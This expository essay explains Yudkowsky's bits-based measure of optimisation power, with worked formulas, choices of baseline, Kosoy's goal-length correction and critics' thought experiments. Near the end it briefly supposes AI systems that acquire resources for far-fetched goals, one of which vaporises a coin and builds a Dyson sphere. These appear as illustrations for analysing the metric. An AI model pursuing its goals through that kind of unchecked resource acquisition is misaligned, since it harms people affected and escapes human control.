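# Optimisation power: measuring in bits how far an agent steers outcomes away from chance

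## What optimisation power measures and how to calculate it

Optimisation power measures how far an agent, or a blind process such as natural selection, steers events away from what chance would have produced. An agent's score, in bits, depends on the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by its own preferences, as the one it brought about. Each halving of that share adds one bit, so a share of one half scores 1 bit, a quarter scores 2, and one in a million scores about 20. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed the measure in 2008 in a series of short essays.

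The essays start from the odd fact that we can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines visiting a strange city and getting a lift to the airport from a local friend. The passenger cannot predict which way the friend will go at any junction, yet knows before getting into the car where the ride will end. Predictions usually work forward from a starting point, as when an astronomer takes the planets' current positions and runs a model step by step to find where they will be next year. The passenger skips the steps and does not even need to know where in the city the ride begins, but does need to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the streets.

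Chess works the same way. A weak player watching Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would guess the same next move for him as for any lesser grandmaster. The player's belief that Kasparov is stronger must therefore be about the final position rather than the moves, and it assigns more probability to positions that Kasparov has won.

One reader of the essay objected that a pinball's path is just as hard to predict and its end just as easy, since the ball always drops into the hole, yet nobody considers gravity intelligent. Calculating the optimisation power in bits helps answer this objection. Nearly every path through the machine ends in the hole, so a ball that bounces at random has a probability close to 1 of getting there, which corresponds to nearly 0 bits. A car that turns at random would rarely reach an airport in time for a flight, so arriving on time corresponds to many more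 bits.

### Outcomes, preferences and probabilities

*Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines optimisation power using the agent's preference ordering and a measure of the space of outcomes.

The outcome space is the set of all results considered possible in a given problem. For one throw of a die, it has six members. For the drive, it might contain every spot in the city where the car could be when the gate closes, or just two members, "at the airport" and "somewhere else". Whoever measures optimisation power has to decide how finely to divide the space.

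A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better and may leave some tied. *Aiming at the Target* (2008), another essay in the series, gives the example A < B ~ C < D ~ E, where the agent likes A least, is indifferent between B and C, and likes D and E best and equally. Yudkowsky pictures the ordering as an archery target, with better outcomes nearer the centre and tied outcomes on the same ring. The ordering does not record how much better one outcome is than another, so D could be slightly better than C or a thousand times better. Alex Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023) likewise notes that orderings alone give no meaning to how bad a state is, only to whether it is better or worse than another.

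A utility function gives each outcome a number, which shows how much better one outcome is than another as well as how they rank. Suppose a traveller assigns 0 to missing a flight, 9 to arriving just in time and 10 to arriving an hour early. A second traveller, who hates to rush, assigns 0, 1 and 10, so both rank the outcomes in the same order. Each can choose between arriving just in time for certain and a coin flip between arriving an hour early and missing the flight. The flip has an expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities) of 5 for both. The first traveller should choose to arrive just in time, which has a utility of 9, and the second should take the flip, because arriving just in time has a utility of only 1. The ordering alone can't determine which option each should choose. Optimisation power in its basic form uses only the ordering, so the two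 travellers get the same score for the same arrival.

The last ingredient is a probability measure, which gives every set of outcomes a share between 0 and 1. The whole space gets 1, and the shares of sets that do not overlap add up to the share of their union. A fair die gives the set "five or six" a share of one third, while a loaded die can give it a different share. If all outcomes have equal shares, a set's share is the number of outcomes in it divided by the total number of outcomes. More generally, the measure represents the probabilities that outcomes would have had without the agent's steering. This is the baseline distribution, and changing it can greatly change the score.

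For a finite set of equally likely outcomes, the optimisation power of an outcome *x* is

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of all outcomes}}$$

and for any baseline distribution *P* it is

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 P(\{y : y \succeq x\}),$$

where $y \succeq x$ means that *y* is at least as good as *x*. The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power of 2 that equals it: the logarithm of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the logarithm of 1/8 is −3. The minus sign in front turns the score into a positive number.

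Take a problem with eight equally likely outcomes, X0 to X7, to which the agent gives the utilities 0 to 7.

| Outcome reached | Outcomes at least as good | Share | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 bits |
| X1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 bits |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 bits |
| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

Two of the eight outcomes, X6 and X7, are at least as good as X6, so an agent that gets X6 has a share of a quarter and a score of 2 bits. The worst outcome always scores 0, and with eight outcomes the highest possible score is 3 bits. The scores rise unevenly even though the utilities rise evenly. Going from X0 to X1 adds 0.19 bits, and going from X6 to X7 adds 1 bit. The score depends only on how the outcomes are ranked, so raising the utility of X7 from 7 to ten trillion would not change any score in the table.

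Where the outcomes form a continuum there is nothing to count, and an integral takes the place of the sum:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \int_{y \succeq x} p(y)\,dy,$$

with *p* as the baseline's probability density. Yudkowsky's target makes this concrete. Suppose that a blindfolded thrower is equally likely to hit any point on a round board, and that nearer the centre is better. The points at least as good as a dart at distance *r* from the centre fill a disc of radius *r*. On a board of radius *R* that disc has a share of (*r*/*R*)² of the area, so the score is 2 log₂(*R*/*r*). A dart halfway out scores 2 bits and a dart at an eighth of the radius scores 6. Each further halving of the distance adds 2 bits, without limit, and a dart at the exact centre would score infinity. In practice the precision of the ruler sets the ceiling.

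### Why the score is a logarithm

Raw shares soon become too small to handle. In Yudkowsky's example, shuffling the letters of a book at random would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. A chance of one in a trillion is only about 40 bits. The chance of typing one particular string of 100 letters at random, from an alphabet of 26, is about 3 in 10¹⁴², or 470 bits.

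Logarithms also connect the score to information theory, in which an event of probability *p* has a surprisal of −log₂ *p* bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a six on a fair die has 2.58 bits. Optimisation power is the surprisal, under the baseline, of an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred. The terminology is still not settled. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) credits Altair with a quantity of this kind called "absolute optimization", the number of bits needed to describe how far up the ordering a state is. The research group Dovetail also measures optimisation in bits of surprisal but reserves "optimization power" for optimisation per unit of time.

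Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits because its throws are easier to predict. In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the score of one outcome corresponds to its surprisal, and the average score over a distribution corresponds to an entropy. Yudkowsky calls his score the negentropy (entropy with the sign reversed) of a system relative to a preference ordering, which is a little loose for a single outcome.

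The comparison with physics is still useful, as Yudkowsky shows with the example of a switch. One position saves the world, the other destroys it, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the good position counts as 1 bit of optimisation. By the second law of thermodynamics, this must release a bit of entropy somewhere else, for instance as a photon of waste heat. But nobody cares about the photon, so disorder has gone down relative to people's preferences. Yudkowsky argues that if people cared about the waste heat as much as about the switch, the second law would make optimisation impossible.

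Because the score is a surprisal, Yudkowsky also reads it as evidence. An outcome that would be very improbable without an optimiser is a strong reason to believe that there is one. But any particular string of 30 coin flips has a chance of only about one in a billion, so someone could look at the result, declare that a hidden mind had wanted exactly that string, and credit the mind with 30 bits. Yudkowsky's answer is that supposing a mind must shorten the description of what happened. Specifying which string the mind wanted takes 30 bits, as many as the supposition explains, so it saves nothing. "My friend wants me to catch my flight" is a short description that predicts where many different drives will end. Preferences are also unnecessary when a simple regularity predicts as well, as with a coin that always comes up heads.

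A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the score is based on a tail probability, the chance of doing this well *or better*, whereas an update on evidence compares how probable the actual event is with an optimiser and without one. Suppose that any optimiser in the situation would reach at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence *against* an optimiser, even though chance would equal or beat it only once in 1,024 tries. A high score therefore supports the presence of an optimiser only to the extent that an optimiser would have been likely to produce a score like it.

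### Whether bits add up

People often prefer logarithms because they make the scores of independent problems add. Two problems are independent if, under the baseline, the result of one does not affect the probabilities in the other. Their shares then multiply, so the logarithms add. For example, if an agent faces two independent copies of the eight-outcome problem and reaches X6 in one and X7 in the other, the shares are 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/32, and the score is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

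The combined score depends on what "at least as good" means for a pair of results. If a pair has to be at least as good in both problems, the score is 5 bits, because only (X6, X7) and (X7, X7) qualify out of 64 possible pairs, and 2/64 is 1/32. But most agents with two problems would accept a loss in one for a gain in the other. If this agent ranks pairs by the sum of their utilities, its total is 13, and three pairs total at least 13, the same two and (X7, X6). The share is then 3/64 and the score is about 4.4 bits.

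The joint score can never exceed the sum of the separate scores. Any pair that is at least as good in both problems also has at least as high a total, so ranking by totals can only add pairs to the count, and a larger share means fewer bits. The joint score equals the sum if the agent gets the best outcome in both problems (one pair in 64 is 6 bits, which is 3 + 3), but it can be far lower elsewhere. With X0 in one problem and X7 in the other, the separate scores add up to 3 bits, but 36 of the 64 pairs have a total of 7 or more, so the joint score is 0.8 bits. The joint score also depends on how much the agent cares about each problem. If the second problem only breaks ties in the first, nine pairs are at least as good as (X6, X7), and the score drops to 2.8 bits.

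With many problems the difference becomes very large. For example, an agent might face 100 switches, each equally likely to be on or off by chance, and want as many as possible to be on. If it gets 60 on, scoring each switch separately gives 1 bit for each of those 60 and nothing for the rest, a total of 60 bits. Scoring the whole result gives only 5.1 bits, because chance alone turns on 60 or more switches about 2.8 per cent of the time.

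Requiring an outcome to be "good in both" problems does not justify the higher figure, because that rule gives only a partial ordering. It does not rank (X6, X7) against (X7, X6), since each is better in one problem, and Yudkowsky's definition requires a preference ordering in which any two outcomes are either tied or ranked. The two problems must also be independent. If the second always had the same result as the first, reaching X7 in both would have a one-in-eight chance, which gives 3 bits, not 6.

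### Outcomes, plans and agents

So far we have calculated optimisation power for an outcome. We can also calculate it for a plan or an agent, and the three numbers can differ widely for the same drive to the airport.

Suppose the friend has 64 possible routes, and a car turning at random would reach the airport on time once in 1,024 tries. The motorway gives a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time, one other route is equally good, and the other 62 are worse. The friend takes the motorway, a lorry overturns, and the passenger misses the flight. The *outcome* scores 0 bits, since every possible outcome is at least as good as this one. The *plan* scores 5 bits, because only 2 of the 64 routes have an expected utility as high. If the friend makes the trip 20 times and arrives on time for 19 of them, each success scores 10 bits and the failure 0, so the *agent* averages 9.5 bits per trip.

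Yudkowsky allows for the second of these numbers, the score of a plan, if we know the probabilities of the plan's consequences or can measure them by repetition. We also need a utility function, because an ordering of outcomes cannot rank gambles. The score is then the improbability of such a high expected utility among all possible plans. He extends this to devices, which are valued for their consequences. A Toyota Corolla has roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost every other arrangement of them is useless for getting to a supermarket. A small fraction of the arrangements would make a faster or safer car, so the Corolla's score is huge but below the maximum.

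An agent that picks at random still averages more than 0 bits over many trials, because no outcome scores below 0 to offset the positive scores. Random picks among the eight outcomes of the earlier problem would average 1.09 bits, and on a continuum without ties, such as the dartboard, random throws average 1.44. An average of one or two bits is therefore weak evidence of steering unless one compares it with the chance average for the same problem.

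Another quantity from information theory does start from zero. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each outcome one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, and then averages these logarithms using the first distribution:

$$D(A \,\|\, P) = \sum_x A(x) \log_2 \frac{A(x)}{P(x)}$$

KL divergence measures how far the distribution of outcomes that an agent produces, *A*, is from the baseline, *P*. A coin that lands heads three times in four has a divergence of 0.19 bits from a fair coin, and one that always lands heads has a divergence of 1 bit. The blind picker's distribution is the baseline, so its divergence is 0. An agent that gets X6 half of the time and X7 the other half has a divergence of 2 bits, while its average optimisation power is 2.5 bits. But KL divergence does not depend on the agent's preferences, so an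 agent that split its results evenly between X0 and X1 would also have a divergence of 2 bits. Averaging is only one of several ways to score an agent whose results are uncertain.

Comparing an agent's policy with other policies can also give a score for the whole agent. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. For example, "follow the airport signs, and if a road is shut take the next one" still works when a street is closed, unlike a fixed list of turns. Evan Hubinger's *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020) gives an AI model a score of −log₂ *q*\* if it behaves like a system that draws a policy at random from the best fraction *q*\* of all policies. For a model with 10 bits, that fraction is 1/1,024. Yudkowsky does not treat the number of bits alone as a measure of intelligence. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), he suggests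 also dividing by the resources that the agent used.

Yudkowsky grants that nobody can calculate these numbers exactly for most real problems. He offers the definition as a standard to measure against, like the ideal of updating on evidence over every possible hypothesis. Part of the difficulty is choosing a baseline, because Hubinger's score needs a probability distribution over policies before "the best 1/1,024" is defined. His definition leaves that distribution open, but he suggests giving simple policies more weight than complex ones, so that an agent scores more bits if its goal takes a more complex policy to achieve.

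## Which random baseline to compare with

An agent's score depends on the baseline as well as on what the agent did. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a line, takes ten steps, each to the left or right, and wants to end up as far right as possible. It steps right every time. It could have ended in 11 places, one for each number of right steps from 0 to 10. If all 11 are equally likely under the baseline, the far right end has a probability of 1/11 and the agent scores 3.5 bits. If the baseline is an agent that flips a coin before every step, that probability is 1/1,024 and the score is 10 bits. If the baseline agent flips a coin only once, to choose between always going left and always going right, the probability is 1/2 and the score is 1 bit.

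The three baselines also disagree about the other end points, and not by a constant factor:

| Right steps out of ten | End points equally likely | A coin flip for every step | One coin flip for the whole walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 bits | 10 bits | 1 bit |
| 9 | 2.5 bits | 6.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 8 | 1.9 bits | 4.2 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 0.9 bits | 0.7 bits | 1 bit |
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

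An agent that takes five steps each way ends where it began. The single coin flip baseline gives this agent its highest score, though it gives the perfect walk its lowest. The scores for a perfect result differ more on longer walks. For 100 steps, they are 6.7, 100 and 1.

Within one problem, a better outcome never scores less than a worse one, whatever the baseline, but the choice of baseline can change which agent has the higher average score. Compare an agent that always takes eight right steps out of ten with one that takes ten on half of its walks and none on the other half. The first agent has the higher average if all end points are equally likely (1.9 bits against 1.7), but the lower average if each step is a coin flip (4.2 against 5). The baseline can also change how scores compare between problems. Picking the best of 50 boxes scores 5.6 bits, while a perfect ten-step walk scores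 3.5 bits if end points are equally likely and 10 bits if each step is a coin flip.

### Counting outcomes

Counting requires no theory of how the outcomes come about, but we have to decide what to count, and the score depends on that choice. The walk has 11 end points and 1,024 routes, and only one route leads to the far right. Reaching the far right scores about 3.5 bits if we give each end point an equal share, and 10 bits if we give each route an equal share. Counting routes gives the same score as a baseline that flips a coin for every step.

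Counting outcomes also gives an agent credit for things that would have happened anyway. One critic of purely ordinal measures imagines a list in which the first outcome is that the laws of physics continue to hold, and each of the others is a different way they could break. If the list has a million entries, an agent that prefers the laws to hold scores about 20 bits for doing nothing. Weighting each outcome by its probability fixes this, because the laws continuing to hold has a baseline probability close to 1, which brings the score down to about 0. Equal weights are still correct for a fair die or a well-shuffled pack of cards, but only because we know that rolling and shuffling make the outcomes equally likely.

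### Random actions and random policies

For the drive to the airport, the natural baseline is a car that turns at random at every junction. This kind of baseline depends on what counts as one action. Suppose each step of the ten-step walk requires two signals to the legs, each randomly on or off, and only one of the four combinations moves the agent right. The chance of a right step is then 1/4, and the perfect walk scores 20 bits instead of 10. If we counted each nerve signal as an action, almost anything a person does on purpose would score an enormous number of bits, because random nerve signals produce twitching.

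A random policy can be chosen once and then kept. If all policies are equally likely, this gives the same score for a single walk as flipping a coin at each step, because the policy's choice at each new step is just as unpredictable. The scores differ when the agent repeats the task. Suppose it makes the ten-step walk five times and reaches the far right every time. An agent that flips coins afresh would do that once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so the score is 50 bits. A policy that fixes the ten steps in advance has a 1/1,024 chance of going right at every step, and if it does, it succeeds on all five walks, so the score is only 10 bits.

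Yudkowsky describes a similar double count in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Someone who sees a simple program solve many problems will be no more impressed by all the solutions together than by the writing of the program. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, only had to do the work of optimisation once, although the machine had to search for good moves in every game.

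Hubinger's suggestion to favour simple policies changes the scores a great deal. A common way to do this is to write each policy as a computer program and give a program of *k* bits a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. If the shortest program for an agent's policy is *k* bits long, the agent can score at most *k* bits, because that program alone contributes 2⁻ᵏ to the share of policies that do at least as well. "Always step right" is a very short program, so an agent that follows it scores a few bits at most, whether the walk has ten steps or ten thousand. An agent that follows a route through a maze with a hundred patternless turns could score around 100 bits, unless a shorter program (say, "keep a hand on the left wall") also gets through.

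### Kosoy's correction for the length of the goal

Favouring simple policies leaves a loophole, because whoever does the scoring also chooses the goal. An agent that moves at random has a perfect policy if its goal is taken to be making exactly those movements, and it scores a large number of bits because reproducing them takes a long program. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy closes the loophole by deducting the goal's length from the score.

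Kosoy's measure applies to a policy π. One first proposes a utility function *U* that the policy might be serving and a set of beliefs ζ about the world that it might be acting on. The policy has a goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if, for some choice of *U* and ζ, every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as π's satisfies

$$K(\pi') \ge D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + K(U) + g.$$

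*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something, so *K*(π′) is the length of a rival policy and *K*(*U*) is the length of the goal. The KL divergence is a penalty that grows as the beliefs ζ depart from ζ₀, a default distribution that gives more weight to simple worlds. Without this term, one could make any behaviour look brilliant by assuming the agent is certain that doing anything else would lead to disaster.

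Suppose the shortest program that does as well as the agent takes 500 bits, the goal takes 20 and the beliefs take 10. Then *g* is 500 − 20 − 10 = 470 bits. The staggering agent scores near 0, because a goal that rewards one particular stagger has to contain a description of that stagger, which makes *K*(*U*) about as large as *K*(π). Kosoy notes that if we fix the goal and the beliefs, *g* is essentially Yudkowsky's score with policies in place of outcomes and 2⁻ᴷ as the baseline weight. The subtraction matters when goals differ, because an agent with a complicated goal needs a long program just to hold the goal, and that length would otherwise count as skill.

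Program length, *K*, also leaves out running time. The rules of chess are short, and so is a program that plays perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end. That program would never finish in practice, but its *K* is small, so perfect chess would score almost nothing. Kosoy therefore gives another version in which a policy's complexity includes the time and memory needed to run the program and to prepare it beforehand. The times enter as logarithms, so searching through all strings of *n* bits adds roughly as much complexity as writing *n* bits into the program. Perfect chess then has very high complexity, while the rules and the goal remain simple, so *g* can be high.

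The simplicity weighting depends on the choice of programming language, since a program can be short in one language and long in another. Hibbard (2008) showed that a related measure of intelligence, proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is biased unless one restricts the universal machine (in effect, the programming language) that defines it. Kosoy argues that *g* is much less sensitive to this choice, because switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two. A translator of a few hundred bits matters little for scores in the millions, but it would be much larger than any of the ten-step walk's scores in the table above. In any ordinary language, "always step right" is also about as long as the goal "be as far right as possible", so Kosoy's measure would give the perfect walk roughly 0 bits.

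### The world without the agent

Yudkowsky describes the baseline as how probable the outcome would be in the absence of optimisation. A short summary of the essay, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, instead refers to how improbable the fulfilment of a process's goals would be without that process, in which case other optimisers may still be present.

Matt MacDermott, a researcher who has compared several measures of optimisation, gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. The room can end up tidy or untidy, and its owner puts the chance that it would end up tidy without the robot at 1/2,048. If the room ends up tidy with the robot, the robot scores 11 bits. If the owner had put the chance at one in a million, the score would have been about 20 bits. A probability of 0 would make the score infinite, so the owner has to assign some chance to the room ending up tidy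 without the robot.

If a flatmate also tidies the room every other day, the room would be tidy half of the time without the robot, so the same robot doing the same work scores 1 bit. A baseline that excludes all optimisation also excludes the flatmate's tidying, and the score returns to 11 bits. The first score is useful to an owner deciding whether to buy the robot, because it measures the difference the robot makes in this flat with this flatmate, while the second is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how good the robot is at tidying.

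We also have to decide what replaces the robot. An empty floor, a switched-off robot and a robot that moves at random all remove its steering, but the last might knock things over and make a tidy room less likely still, which would raise the score. A room without a robot is also never identical to a room with one, so to treat "tidy" as the same outcome in both, we have to leave the robot out of the description. That's easy when there are only two outcomes, but much harder when the agent changes nearly everything, as when someone asks how likely present-day London would have been without people.

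### What chance scores

The average of 1.44 bits for random throws at a dartboard holds for any continuous scale without ties. The best tenth of outcomes comes up a tenth of the time, the best hundredth a hundredth of the time, and so on, which means that the share *u* of outcomes at least as good as the one drawn is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The average score is therefore

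$$\int_0^1 -\log_2 u \; du = \frac{1}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44 \text{ bits.}$$

Ties can only lower the average chance score. In MacDermott's room, the chance score is 11 bits once in 2,048 tries and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.005 bits. A score of 1 bit per trial would therefore be far above chance in the room, though unremarkable on a dartboard.

Best-of-*N* selection is the simplest way to do better than chance. Draw *N* candidates from the baseline, independently of one another, and keep the best. The average score is then

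$$\frac{H_N}{\ln 2}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N},$$

where *H*ₙ is the *N*-th harmonic number. To see why, take the natural logarithm of each candidate's share and drop the minus sign. The results are distributed like the lifetimes of light bulbs that last for one year on average and do not age. The best candidate corresponds to the last bulb still burning. With *N* bulbs alight, the first fails after 1/*N* of a year on average, the next after a further 1/(*N* − 1), and the last bulb, once it is alone, takes another full year. These waits add up to *H*ₙ, and dividing by ln 2 converts the total to bits. For *N* = 8 it comes to 3.9 bits.

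The KL divergence of the selected outcomes from the baseline gives a lower figure. At a share *u*, the best of *N* candidates has a probability density of *N*(1 − *u*)ᴺ⁻¹, against a density of 1 for a single draw. The average logarithm of that ratio is

$$\log_2 N - \frac{N-1}{N \ln 2}.$$

| Candidates (*N*) | Average optimisation power | KL divergence from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 bits | 0 bits |
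| 2 | 2.16 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 4 | 3.01 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 8 | 3.92 bits | 1.74 bits |
| 16 | 4.88 bits | 2.65 bits |
| 1,024 | 10.83 bits | 8.56 bits |

With one candidate there is no selection, so the KL divergence is 0, but the average optimisation power is not. For large *N*, both columns rise by about 1 bit whenever *N* doubles and stay about 2.3 bits apart. A report of "4 bits" of steering should therefore specify the quantity, because 4 bits of average optimisation power requires between 8 and 9 candidates, while 4 bits of KL divergence requires more than 40.

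The doubling follows from the definition of a bit, since each further bit halves the chance that a draw succeeds. An outcome that scores *b* bits or more turns up once in 2ᵇ draws, so a blind search needs 2ᵇ draws on average to find one. The number of draws grows this fast only if each draw starts from scratch. If the ten-step agent could repeat each coin flip until it came up "right" before moving to the next step, it would need about 20 flips for the whole walk. Redrawing complete walks would take 1,024 walks on average, or 10,240 flips.

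One reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed running the calculation backwards, starting from an outcome and estimating how many random candidates an agent would have had to choose from to make it likely. For an outcome in the best 1/1,024, the most likely number is about 1,023. But an estimate from one outcome is very uncertain. Any number from about 240 to 2,700 would make the outcome at least half as likely as 1,023 would, and the agent may have just been lucky with a single draw.

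### Whether the baseline belongs to the observer

The formulas above take the baseline as given. Abram Demski, who studies the foundations of agency, objects that constructing one is harder than it looks. In Yudkowsky's airport example, the baseline is a friend who turns at random at each junction. But the passenger actually believes that the turns are unpredictable and that the car will reach the airport on time whichever way it goes. If the passenger gives a timely arrival a 95 per cent chance, arriving on time scores 0.07 bits against those beliefs.

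To get a higher score, the passenger has to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport while still remembering the streets, the traffic and the car. Demski argues that this selective forgetting requires first identifying which part of the world is the agent. A general procedure for constructing baselines would probably have to include a way to detect agents, so the score can be used to check an agent that someone has already found, but not to find one.

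One reply is that people do this kind of forgetting all the time and get sensible results. We judge a friend's competence, for example, by comparing what they did with what we imagine a typical person would have done in the same situation. Demski accepts this everyday practice but doubts that it has a satisfying mathematical form. Another reply avoids the forgetting by comparing what happened with every course that events could have taken. The agent's own course is included, but it hardly affects the average if most courses lead to outcomes much lower in the ordering. This method still involves choosing a baseline, since someone has to decide how much weight to give each course.

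A separate complaint is that the score depends on what the observer knows. A programmer who knows exactly where their search algorithm will end up won't be surprised by its result. The algorithm is still optimising, because the score measures how surprising the result would be *if there were no optimiser*, and the programmer can work that out while knowing that there is one. Similarly, the 11 bits for MacDermott's robot do not come from doubts about the robot. Learning more about the room can raise or lower the score, and an owner who becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot should give it more credit.

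The baseline probability still has to come from someone's beliefs, and observers take different things for granted. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky admits that people rarely compare a solution with random noise. A solution that a human finds without effort seems probable and unimpressive, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would never find it. In 2008 he used this to explain why so many people thought AI had made no progress. They judged machines against a human baseline, and every performance below it looked equally stupid to them.

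Critics go further and argue that the score seems to describe the observer's beliefs rather than the world. The world takes only one course, and an observer who knew everything about it would know that the robot was always going to tidy the room. The untidy room exists only in someone's imagination. MacDermott answers that the baseline doesn't have to be imagined. An experimenter can put the robot in a messy room and record the result, then set up the same room without the robot and record that result as the baseline. Two people who disagree about the robot can both observe the results.

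This seems to me the best answer to the charge of subjectivity, but it works only

 if something varies from run to run. If an experimenter could restore the room exactly, down to the last particle, and physics left nothing to chance, every run without the robot would end the same way. The baseline probability would be 0 or 1, and the robot would score either infinity or nothing. The 1/2,048 has to come from differences that the experimenter allows, such as different days, different messes or different visitors. Two experimenters who allow different things will get different scores, but each can write down a procedure that others can repeat.

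High scores also take many trials to confirm. If 100 rooms without the robot all stay untidy, the experimenter can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of a tidy room is below about 3 per cent, which supports a score of at least 5 bits. Supporting 11 bits with the same confidence would take about 6,100 untidy rooms. For events that happen once, such as the evolution of life on Earth, nobody can run the comparison, so the baseline has to come from a model.

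The experiment also does not answer Demski's objection, because the experimenter has to know what to remove from the room. This is easier for a robot, which has a casing and an off switch, than for a company, an ant colony or a process spread over many computers, where it is hard to say where the agent stops. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, point out that the division between an agent and its environment is not a clearly defined property of the physical world. Statistical methods can help with part of the problem. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes one by Orseau and colleagues (2018), which compares how well two hypotheses explain a system's behaviour. The hypotheses are that the system is "just a device", or that it is an agent that usually takes the best action for some goal and occasionally acts at random, with simple goals assumed to be more likely than complex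 ones. The method returns a probability that the system is an agent, but someone has to choose which system to observe.

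## Thought experiments about power, luck and competence

A score in bits can clash with ordinary judgements of competence even when everyone agrees on the agent and the baseline. Readers of Yudkowsky's essays began collecting examples within days of his proposal, and the arguments over them show what he and his defenders think the score is for.

### Position and ability

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, observes that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. Suppose both want a bridge over the same river, and that without either of them a bridge would appear once in 1,024 cases. The king orders a bridge and gets it, which scores 10 bits, while the peasant designs a better one that nobody builds and scores 0. Armstrong adds that a crude search program running across the whole internet would outscore a much better program on Colossus, a British codebreaking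 computer of the 1940s. He doesn't consider this a flaw, because he wants to know how powerful a system is in its actual circumstances.

The economist Robin Hanson raised the same difficulty in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, asking Yudkowsky what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. One reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that clever engineers designed. The bridge fits this reply, since somebody competent has to build it, but the king still scores the 10 bits even though the competence is the builders'. Yudkowsky answered that he does not equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain.

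In another reader's example, a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, and Einstein doesn't. If the password is ten random letters, typing it correctly scores 47 bits against random typing, and the money then lets the idiot achieve many more outcomes. His only advantage over Einstein is knowing one more fact, rather than having rank or strength, yet nobody would call him more intelligent. So we can't separate ability from resources by counting whatever is in an agent's head as ability.

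The opposite case is a vastly intelligent AI running on a computer that has sensors and electricity but no connection to anything it could move or anyone it could talk to. It changes nothing outside itself, so it scores no better than chance. One reader took this to show that the measure leaves something out. In the comments on a later essay, someone asked how anyone could tell a chess computer with no outputs from a heavy metal box, and someone else joked that a nearby tree was an excellent chess player that merely had no way to communicate. Anyone who believes in a hidden ability needs a way to check for it. In this case, connecting a screen would reveal good chess from the computer but not from the tree. Until someone connects the screen, the computer's low score accurately reflects its power but doesn't measure its skill.

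Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction between power and intelligence. He says a person who loses their limbs becomes less powerful, but if they can still make the world the way they want it, they must be very intelligent.

A system's score depends on its goal as well as its position. Armstrong compares a system whose goal is to write a brilliant sonnet with an otherwise identical system whose goal is to write one in the Andromeda galaxy. The second will almost certainly fail and score lower, but it is plausibly more dangerous because it has a reason to acquire whatever it needs for the journey. He considers scoring each system on what it would achieve while people tried to stop it, but a system with nearly impossible goals would still score very low. He suggests that the difference between a system's scores with and without opposition might be a better guide.

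### The size of the space

Armstrong also imagines an agent that has to print a whole number, 0 or higher, and prefers smaller ones. It prints 0. A ten-digit printer can print 10¹⁰ different numbers, so if all of them are equally likely under the baseline, the agent scores 33.2 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores 66.4 bits for printing the same 0, because there are more worse numbers it could have printed.

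He built the example on an objection by Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on these essays. Tyler asks for the smallest prime above a million, first with an upper limit of a billion and then of a trillion. The answer is 1,000,003 in both cases and takes the same work to find. But if every whole number in the range is equally likely, the score rises from 29.9 to 39.9 bits.

Tyler adds that many practical searches have no natural limit on the size of the search space. Someone looking for the shortest program that prints the human genome could allow programs of up to 1 gigabyte or up to 10 gigabytes. A sensible search starts with short programs, so allowing the longer programs probably makes no difference to the work. But finding the single best program would score about 8 billion bits in the first case and 80 billion in the second.

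A different baseline removes most of this inflation. Suppose the baseline printer produces random digits and stops after each one with probability one half. It prints 0 about once in 20 tries, so the agent scores a little over 4 bits with either printer. But nothing about the printer or the agent determines that stopping rule, so someone has to choose it.

A small outcome space can also keep a score low. In another reader's example, an AI wants only to make sure that a certain coin will not land heads the next time someone flips it. It vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures most of its light) to power an endless investigation into whether the coin has really gone. The AI distinguishes only two outcomes, and the better one already had a probability of about one half, so it scores at most 1 bit. The score measures only how far the AI moved events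 up its own preference ordering, which ignores what happens to the star, although anyone living nearby would care about that far more than the coin.

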